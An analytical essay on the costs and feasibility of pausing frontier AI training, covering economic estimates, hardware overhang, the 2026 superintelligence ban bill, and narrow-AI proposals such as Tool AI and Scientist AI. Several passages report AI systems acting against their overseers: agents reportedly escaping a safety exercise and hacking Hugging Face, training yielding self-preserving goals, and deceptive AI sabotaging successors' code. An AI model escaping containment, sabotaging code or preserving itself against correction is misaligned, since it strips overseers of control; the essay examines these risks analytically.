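The suspension shows that users can replace a frontier model within days when the restriction applies to only one company. They could do so because alternatives already existed or were about to launch. The order was too brief to show what rivals would develop in response. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it.

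Users had good alternatives, but these did not entrench the order, because it mainly hurt Anthropic rather than users. Even customers who stayed with the company moved to a model at half the price. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to negotiate, and it could offer the government a specific fix.

*Quantitative Analysis* cites a CNBC report that the government asked a rival, OpenAI, to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI complied. But no order withdrew the rivals' models that people were already using, and none limited training, so the episode can't show whether developers would find a way around a training limit.

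If a ban had covered every model as capable as Fable 5, these programmers would still have had Opus 4.8, and they might have managed just as well with it for a few weeks of ordinary coding. Extending the ban to Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 would have taken away the models they fell back on, except for the copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded.

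## Would keeping existing models in use make a training pause cheap?

Programmers who lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026 went back to an older model and got about as much done. They would lose even less at first from a pause in training, because they could keep using every model already on sale. Some people who favor a pause have argued since 2023 that it would therefore do little harm. That is probably true for most users for the first year or so, but their losses would grow with each further year, and investors in AI could lose far more, far sooner.

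### The summer harvest

The argument began as a remark in a private chat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, quoted it on Twitter on March 16, 2023. Six days later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said people could meanwhile enjoy "a long AI summer," benefiting from the systems they already had. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) stated that the pause would not stop anyone from using models already on the market.

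The argument's name and reasoning come from Cleo Nardo's *AI Summer Harvest* (2023). Nardo argues that a laboratory gains nothing by improving models faster than businesses can put them to use, just as a farmer gains nothing by sowing faster than he can harvest.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a business doesn't have to make full use of one generation of models before moving to the next. A company that adopts AI for the first time next year can go straight to the best model on sale. Slow adoption therefore means that existing models have a lot of unused value, but better ones could still add more.

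*No Summer Harvest* (2023), a reply posted that April, argued that a pause would never happen. Its author estimated that training the next leading model would cost $1 billion. If that model raised productivity in American service industries by 3%, it would add about $500 billion a year to the economy. A company that captured 1% of this would make $4 billion in the first year after paying for the training. The author expected some company to take that chance unless governments stopped it, and doubted that the United States and China would trust each other enough to enforce a ban. Widespread use of existing models would strengthen this incentive, since businesses already used to AI could profit from a stronger model sooner.

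A commenter objected that the calculation left out the cost of running the model, and the author admitted the oversight. The estimate of the training cost has held up better. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of a frontier run at about $500 million, and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. But the 3% was a guess, and the result depends almost entirely on it. If it is right, the public would forgo $500 billion a year, and a pause wouldn't be cheap for users either.

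### How much value is still unused?

Economists disagree about how quickly businesses can absorb AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out both positions. Those who expect slow adoption point to regulation, liability, the work of reorganizing companies, and the example of electricity, which took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. Those who expect fast adoption point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and that future systems might solve their own deployment problems. If they did, a training pause would also slow businesses' gains from AI, because it would delay the models that are easiest to adopt.

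So far the economic results lag behind the technology. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) describes several studies of particular jobs that found real gains and a few that found none. It also reports little sign of AI in the productivity figures for whole economies.

Aaron Scher, who helped write MIRI's draft agreement, argues that nobody knows what current models can do, because developers replace them too quickly. A flagship model lasts a few months before a better one arrives, so researchers have little reason to spend years learning to get the most out of it. He thinks the last models explored thoroughly were the BERT family of language models from 2018. The reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 show how much a new method can get from existing technology, and a pause would give people time to look for more such methods.

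*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) concludes that, even without new methods, current models could automate much of the incremental theoretical research that fills most journals. Their output would probably keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because the price of a given capability falls every year.

Existing models may be good enough for many everyday uses. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, compares language models with airliners, which still resemble the Boeing 747 of the 1960s because supersonic travel cost too much for the time it saved. He doubts that a model needs to solve open problems in mathematics to suggest a taco recipe. But airlines could try supersonic flight before concluding that it didn't pay, and a pause would prevent anyone from training a better model to make the same judgment.

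### Better models or better use?

A few studies try to distinguish the benefit of a better model from the benefit of learning to use one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company took ten months to get close, despite putting no limit on spending. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 46% above the starting level by April 2026. That estimate excludes changes that affected the whole company.

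Three new Claude models came out during the study. After each release, output did not rise significantly more among developers who used AI than among colleagues who didn't. That seems to support the view that existing models can keep producing gains without new ones, but only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, too few for a precise comparison. The share of code changes labelled as AI-written rose fastest after one of those releases, Claude Opus 4.5. Developers may have used AI more because the models were better, and this method would count the resulting output as a gain from use.

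Hua looked at model upgrades as well as the suspension. In the week after developers switched to a newer Claude model, they completed 2.4% more code changes than developers who didn't switch, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. Three upgrades a year at 2.4% would add 7% to output, while three at the top of the interval would add 34%. Both figures are consistent with the data, as is no gain at all. A week is also a short time to discover what a new model can do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains that users who have learned not to ask for something won't ask a new model for it straight away, so a comparison can miss the improvement.

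In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to either the image generator DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. The newer model produced closer copies. Feeding the descriptions written for DALL-E 2 into DALL-E 3 gave 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people changing their descriptions to suit the better model.

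A pause before DALL-E 3's release would have prevented the whole gain, including the half that came from users adapting, because they were adapting to what the new model could do.

Gains from teaching people to use existing models are more likely to survive a pause. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which people studied a technical subject with or without a language model. Those who were good at questioning the model and checking its answers gained most, while the least skilled gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit. Giving people a map of the subject's concepts narrowed the differences.

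*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gives the most useful figures for estimating what a pause would cost. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did typical tasks, either alone or with one of 13 models. Having a model raised their base earnings per minute by 81%. Each year of model progress cut task time by a further 8%.

The quality of their work also improved with AI, but graders gave it about 4.35 out of 7 whether people used the best models or the weakest. The best models working alone scored above 6, so people were making those models' answers worse. This partly supports the case for getting more from existing models during a pause, since users could get better results by interfering less. But if companies let models work alone, better models would again produce better work, and a pause would delay that improvement.

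### What investors would lose

AI developers depend on new models more than their customers do. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recover a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. Even with this early income, a model may not earn back what was spent developing it. *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* (2026) estimates that GPT-5 earned about $3 billion after running costs, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before its release.

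Ball was objecting to governments delaying the release of finished models. Under a pause on all training, by contrast, the best existing models would keep their lead for longer because nobody could train a stronger one, and laboratories would save much of what they now spend on training. Competitors could still catch up by distillation and push prices down, but a leading laboratory's profits might well rise in the first year.

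An AI company that kept selling its existing models during a pause could still lose much of its value, because investors are paying mostly for growth. Suppose an investor wants a return of 10% a year and expects the company's profits to grow by 8% a year indefinitely. Under the standard formula, the company is worth next year's profit divided by the difference between the two rates, or 50 times that profit. If a pause cut expected growth to 5%, the company would be worth only 20 times the same profit. Its owners' shares would lose 60% of their value, even if customers had not yet lost anything.

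A training pause would threaten data centers less than laboratories because data centers can run old models as well as train new ones. Ball says that their builders are counting on a worldwide market for American AI, which a pause would leave open. But demand for existing models might not fill all the new data centers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the hundreds of billions of dollars already going into AI "a bet on uncertain returns" even without a pause.

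This makes a pause politically different from the halt in reactor building, whose costs were spread thinly across the public. A few large companies would bear the first costs of a training pause and would know exactly what they had lost. They could afford to fight the pause even if their customers didn't mind it.

### A rough estimate for users

In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (September 2026) reported having seen no great analysis of how much benefit would be lost for each year of a pause. Guthmann imagined a fairly generous pause, in which anyone could download models as good as today's best, make small adjustments to them, improve the software around them and reorganize companies to use them.

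Merali's method multiplies the share of work that AI can speed up (19.9%), the share of costs that goes to labor (57%) and the productivity gain on each task. As a simple illustration, suppose people use AI for half of that work in an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the American one. With the 81% gain Merali measured, existing models would add 4.6% to output, or about $1.4 trillion a year. The table shows how much more AI would have added per year without a pause, depending on how quickly better models would have cut the time a task takes.

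| Yearly cut in task time without a pause (illustrative) | Yearly loss after a 1-year pause | Yearly loss after a 3-year pause | Share of AI's benefit kept after 1 and 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $63 billion | $190 billion | 96%, 88% |
| 8% | $270 billion | $880 billion | 84%, 61% |
| 30% | $1.3 trillion | $5.9 trillion | 51%, 19% |

The middle row uses Merali's measured rate. The first row applies if, as Raffel suspects, models are already good enough for many purposes, and the last applies if AI agents improve much faster than the chatbots Merali tested.

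In the middle case, users keep most of the benefit for a year but lose more than a third of it after three years. They might not feel poorer, because adoption would continue. If businesses went from using AI for a quarter of the suitable work to using it for half, existing models would add about $700 billion a year more than before, well above the $270 billion lost to a one-year pause. But businesses would also have adopted AI without a pause, so this gain doesn't cancel the loss.

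A limit on training compute alone would cost less than the table's estimates. Merali attributes about 56% of the yearly improvement to larger training runs and the rest to better methods, which could keep improving under such a limit. The middle row's first-year loss would then fall from about $270 billion to about $150 billion, though Merali's estimate of the effect of compute is imprecise.

Accounting for other omissions would raise the estimated cost. The calculation fixes the share of work that AI can do, but a stronger model might take on entirely new tasks or make scientific discoveries. Merali's tasks also took less than an hour. The loss would continue after the pause if progress resumed at its old speed and stayed a year or more behind where it would have been. In the other direction, the figures leave out any harm that a pause might prevent.

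Merali expects improving models to raise American productivity by 19.9% over a decade. The same formula gives 9.2% if models are frozen. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* used its own users' conversations to calculate that current models could add 1.8% a year to productivity growth for ten years. After accounting for tasks that Claude fails at, the company later cut that estimate by about half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. The lower estimate comes to roughly 9% over the decade, close to Merali's figure for frozen models. The agreement may be partly luck, but both results suggest that existing models are very valuable and that stopping there for ten years would forgo large economic gains.

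### Existing models can help to build their successors

Existing models may not be safe to keep in use during a training pause, because people could use them for AI research. If that doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a fixed limit on training compute would remain effective for only half as long.

A model that never improves can speed up research only so far, because people still have to do whatever it can't. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for this ceiling:

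Maximum research capacity = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the amount of human research labor, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for too little on another. If σ is 0, extra work on one task can't make up for a shortfall on another, so AI that handles half the tasks can at most double research capacity, and AI that handles 90% can at most multiply it by ten. If σ is 0.5, those limits rise to four times and a hundred times.

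So there is a ceiling, but it could be very high, and researchers would reach it only with unlimited computing power, which they wouldn't have. This makes runaway progress less likely during a pause, but progress could still be several times faster than before.

Scher's point about unexplored abilities makes this worse. He considers the possibility that today's best models could automate 95% of current AI research tasks if a strong team worked on them for four years, with a tenth of the computing power that went into their initial training. He says most people who worry about AI would call that false, but that nobody can show it is. One reply was that researchers could estimate this fairly well by extrapolating from past trends. Either way, years of exploring existing models' abilities would make the models more valuable, but also better at AI research. A government could forbid using them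 for that research, but it would struggle to tell an engineer who is improving a training method from one who is writing ordinary software.

### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

Chip makers could keep improving their products during a pause. When it ended, developers might immediately train far larger models and make several years of progress in a few months. People call this stored-up potential an overhang. A commenter on Nardo's post raised this concern in 2023, and also feared that cheap hardware would let hundreds or thousands of groups, rather than a handful, train powerful models.

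Jeffrey Heninger, whose case study of nuclear power appears earlier, looked for the same pattern in other technologies. He searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for one that rose steadily, stopped for an outside reason, then rose rapidly toward its old trend when the obstacle went away.

The closest example Heninger found was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't resume in earnest until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, though it never quite caught up with the earlier trend. Optical cables showed a similar pause and jump, but the pause was technical, because engineers needed three improvements at once before the next generation would work. Alcohol was another test, since the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933.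 Heninger couldn't find good figures on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

He concluded that a jump is possible but that we shouldn't expect one by default. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled workers leave a field they can't develop, and the makers of its main components lose a customer, so those components improve more slowly too.

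The search is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests, because very few of those technologies seem to have gone through a long halt that was imposed from outside and later ended. One partial jump among a handful of such cases would not be reassuring.

Heninger's explanations also apply poorly to a summer harvest. If everyone kept using AI, chip makers would keep their customers, laboratories would keep their revenue and engineers would have good reasons to stay. A more successful harvest would produce a larger overhang. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If companies kept adding chips at that rate to run existing models, then on the day a three-year pause ended they could start a training run 125 times as large as before the pause.

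Governments could avoid this by raising the limit gradually. Nardo favored letting training runs grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude (about 58%) a year. At that rate, developers would need more than ten years to use up the 125-fold increase, and inspectors would have to monitor the developers' chips throughout.

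## Can narrower AI replace what frontier AI is wanted for?

Existing models could meet most users' needs during a short pause, but a permanent limit would require alternatives that keep improving. Some researchers think they can build these by leaving out the properties that make frontier AI dangerous. How well this would work depends on what people want frontier AI for.

| Use | Plausible substitute? |
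|---|---|
| Scientific and medical results | Yes for well-defined problems, such as forecasting storms; partly for open-ended research |
| Ordinary work | Partly, through tools that people supervise, though the work would be slower |
| Automated AI research | Very little, because faster progress is both the benefit and the danger |
| Military and intelligence advantage | Yes for particular tasks; no for a lead over rivals |

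### What the 2026 bill would ban

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and pause "advanced" AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

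*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," if developers could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is a product-based rule, so a developer could not escape it by reaching the same ability with less training compute. But officials would have to judge what a model can do, which is much harder than counting the operations used to train it.

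The word "matches" could make the ban very broad. On September 3, the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with roughly human ability across most subjects. If he is right, the permanent ban might cover a model people already use.

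The definition based on human performance also doesn't mention autonomy. It would cover a system that only answered questions, if the answers were as good as people's in enough fields.

A narrow system would escape that definition but might still have the "superintelligence precursor characteristics" that the bill also bans. Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. A hurricane model has none of these, but a specialized biology model might well be able to help design weapons, even if its makers built it to find medicines. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs," so officials would have to decide which biology tools to allow.

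### Aguirre's proposal for powerful tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (competence in many subjects) and high intelligence (great skill at intellectual tasks). He would forbid systems that have all three and allow most others, which he calls Tool AI.

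*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, gives examples of AI systems with only one of three properties: autonomy, generality and high skill. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, is highly skilled at a single game. Systems with two of the properties would be more useful but would need much more careful management. Aguirre thinks AI tools can still be dangerous, but compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

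Engineers would connect several limited models to get broad ability without relying on one dangerous model. For example, one model might read medical papers and another predict the shapes of molecules, while ordinary software passed results between them and waited for a researcher's approval. The system would be capable and general, but people could follow what it was doing.

If part of a system acted on its own, its maker would have to state and justify the probability that it would exceed its limits. Aguirre hopes mathematical proofs could eventually guarantee, for instance, that a person can always switch the system off. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but nobody can yet do this for a large AI model.

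Aguirre argues that such tools could deliver almost everything people want from AI. Society already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, so it can give them better instruments instead of replacing them. He concedes that cures would take longer, which he calls "a real cost." But he argues that society could still build AGI later, once it knew how to do so safely, and that almost everyone would then benefit. People who died of disease in the meantime would not benefit, so his argument depends on the risk of rushing outweighing their loss.

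He also expects Tool AI to displace many workers and make online manipulation more effective. He would restrict the public release of powerful tools because people can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model.

The proposal has precedents. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, that self-modifying agents would become less useful even as they became easier to build, because other AI systems could already do what people wanted from them. Neither writer can rule out that the owner of a connected system will remove the step where it waits for approval, leaving a system that is autonomous, general and highly capable.

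### How Bengio's Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks the problem begins in training. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes two stages. A model first learns to imitate text by people who had goals of their own. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks and pleasing human raters. Both stages can produce goals that nobody chose, and staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

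Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the latest design, which has four main steps:

1. Software labels the training text. Most of it becomes a record that somebody said something, while measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.
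2. A model called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, by looking for explanations that fit the whole record.
3. Training scores the Predictor only on that fixed record, and never rewards it for what happens after it gives an answer.
4. Separate code passes users' questions to the Predictor and also asks it how likely the answer is to cause harm. If releasing the answer adds too much risk, the code withholds it.

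The labels let the Predictor learn from what people say without assuming that it is true. Suppose a rumor has a 10% chance of being true, and people would repeat it 80% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. A model that only imitated people would learn to repeat the rumor, even though hearing it should raise its probability only to about 13% (0.08 ÷ 0.62).

The third step is meant to stop the Predictor from acquiring goals. If developers rewarded a model for accurately forecasting future events, it could earn more reward by making the world easier to predict, or by persuading people to give it more computing power. Training on a fixed record rewards neither strategy.

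Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They argue that serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, and that nothing in training pushes the model toward that combination. If harm required 20 particular errors and each independently had a one-in-ten chance of occurring, the probability of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But one flaw in a neural network can cause many errors at once, so the real probability depends heavily on whether the assumptions hold. The proof also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, deliberate misuse, or larger systems that use the Predictor to act.

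A Predictor could still help to plan research by estimating how much each proposed experiment would teach scientists, who could then choose which to run. An experiment would settle which of two theories is right if they predicted different results with certainty, but it would not help to decide between them if they predicted the same result.

Very little of this exists yet. The 2026 design lists what the labeling software must do but does not provide a finished algorithm. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, began in June 2025 with $40 million from donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Scientist AI will first be used to check the actions of other companies' models and block harmful ones. That would make frontier AI safer to use but would not replace it. LawZero announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources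 to train and test the main components (LawZero 2026).

A full replacement would also take a lot of compute to train. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a version able to act would probably need about as much as the leading models, and that his guarantees require training from scratch. MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore forbid it without an exemption. If it worked as well as Bengio hopes, it might also meet the 2026 bill's definition of superintelligence.

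### Why tools tend to become agents

A tool such as Google Maps works out a good route and displays it, while an agent would also drive the car. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that people will keep turning tools into agents because agents are more useful, and gives two reasons.

One economic reason is that the better AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Suppose a job takes a person an hour, while an AI can do it in five minutes and a person needs 15 minutes to check the result. With the check, the job gets done three times as fast as by the person working alone. Without it, the job gets done 12 times as fast. Even an AI that did its part instantly could make the checked job only four times as fast.

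The person may not add much safety either. In the computer-assisted chess tournaments Gwern describes, players at first improved on the computer's moves, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games. In Merali's experiment with office workers, described earlier, the best models' answers also scored higher before people worked on them than after.

Gwern's other reason is that agents can learn better. A system that chooses which data to study, which experiment to run next and when to stop can learn more from the same effort than one that takes whatever it is given. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

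That last argument is correct, but it compares performance without considering danger, and a somewhat weaker tool could still be a good substitute. An AI that chooses the next laboratory experiment also needs much less freedom than one that acts on the open internet. Axios reported that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. A system that could only recommend experiments could not have done that by itself.

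The economic argument is harder to answer, and Bengio now largely accepts it. He told 80,000 Hours that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents," and he is extending his design to produce an agent. In outline, software lists possible actions, uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve the user's goal, and carries out the best one that passes the harm check. Bengio hopes to preserve the safety guarantees by training the part that chooses actions together with the part that checks them, so that the chooser doesn't learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

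A rule that allows predictors but bans agents is therefore easy to get around. A company could sell a lawful predictor and let customers write the software that turns its answers into actions. Someone could also leave out the harm check, as Bengio acknowledges. So although careful users could substitute a very capable predictor for an agent, careless users could use the same predictor to get around the ban. Regulators would have to control how people use predictors as well as how developers train them. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that even a successful Scientist AI would suffer the same alignment failures as agents.

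Timing is another problem. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics worry Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter because frontier models are advancing so quickly. A ban on frontier training would give LawZero more time, but legislators might be reluctant to pass one until they had seen that the substitute works.

### A hurricane model and a physics test

The best evidence for narrow AI comes from weather forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center now uses a specialized hurricane model from Google DeepMind. The model can't write software or send email, but forecasters don't need it to. In the 2025 season, it was among the most accurate at predicting storms' paths.

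Weather forecasting suits a specialized model unusually well because scientists have decades of measurements, the question stays the same, and forecasts can be checked within days. Medical research suits one less well. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a computer can check a proposed mathematical result at almost no cost, while a biological experiment is slow, expensive and only partly informative. An AI that helped with the whole research process would have to reason over days or months, connect many kinds of evidence and revise its ideas when results came back. That requires much more generality than weather forecasting, though Zitnik would still let scientists choose the experiments.

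General models are getting better at open-ended scientific problems. amorehead's *A bittersweet lesson in the learning* reports that Claude Fable 5, a general model, took a clear lead on DiscoverPhysics, a test of whether AI can work out unfamiliar physical laws. It led in both accuracy and the quality of its explanations. amorehead asks whether larger models are simply better at such work, or whether researchers first need to find the right design to scale up. One leaderboard isn't enough to answer that, and answers on a physics test are much easier to check than new medicines.

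Specialized models seem to do best when the question is fixed and data is plentiful. General models probably have the advantage when the work involves deciding what to ask, reading widely or writing new software. A ban on stronger general models would therefore slow medical research, but much progress could continue. Most AI models for science come from universities and government institutions, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes, so many of their makers don't depend on selling frontier models. Weather models are an exception, because companies lead their development.

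Few office jobs consist of one fixed question. A lawyer or programmer could use a set of supervised tools for much of the day, but an employer who wants to hand over whole projects would find them a poor replacement. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies build agents because users want them. A ban on agents would take away something those users want, even if most of them kept a useful assistant.

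### Automating AI research

AI companies want systems that can design their own successors with little human help. Supervised tools would be an especially poor substitute, because the companies want to stop waiting for people to choose experiments and read the results.

A tool that removed this delay in progress toward superintelligence would bring back the harm that a ban is meant to prevent, unlike a safer refrigerant, which can cool food without damaging the ozone layer. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal includes using Scientist AI to help build superintelligence more safely. The 2026 bill would still prohibit this, no matter how honest Scientist AI was.

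An honest predictor could still help safety research. Bengio fears that a deceptive AI might plant hidden flaws in its successors' code, and a trustworthy system could look for them. That would reduce the risk of sabotage, but it might also make companies more willing to automate the rest of the work.

### A lead over rivals

Armed forces and intelligence agencies could do many jobs with narrow AI, such as examining satellite images or finding weaknesses in their own software. Aguirre proposes a national project, modeled on the Apollo program, to develop secure chips, software that engineers can prove is secure, and reliable ways to switch AI systems off. These would protect a country without requiring AGI.

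Narrower AI tools would not give a country a lead over its rivals. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," and said the United States was leading China by a lot. If both countries adopt the same safe tool, both become more capable and the gap between them stays the same. CFC substitutes had no such problem, because a refrigerator works just as well when every competitor uses the same coolant.

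Aguirre argues that if nobody can control superintelligence, the winner of the race to build it gains no power, and the race only decides "which nation superintelligence gets first." This argument gives governments a reason to stop wanting the lead rather than a substitute for it, and it will persuade them only if they believe they would lose control of superintelligence.

A safe design could even weaken that reason. Bengio's guarantees cover what an AI might do because of its own goals, not what its owner might order it to do. A government that trusted its AI to obey would have more to gain from building the strongest one. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an unintended loss of control.

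Some governments may race mainly because they fear falling behind. They need good evidence that their rivals have stopped too more than they need a product, and an agreement with inspections might provide that evidence. The 2026 bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, but its domestic pause would not depend on them, and Casar said some people in the technology industry object to that. Bengio suggests a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and promise not to use it to dominate one another. That might satisfy a government that fears being second, but one that wants to dominate would have to give up the advantage it seeks.
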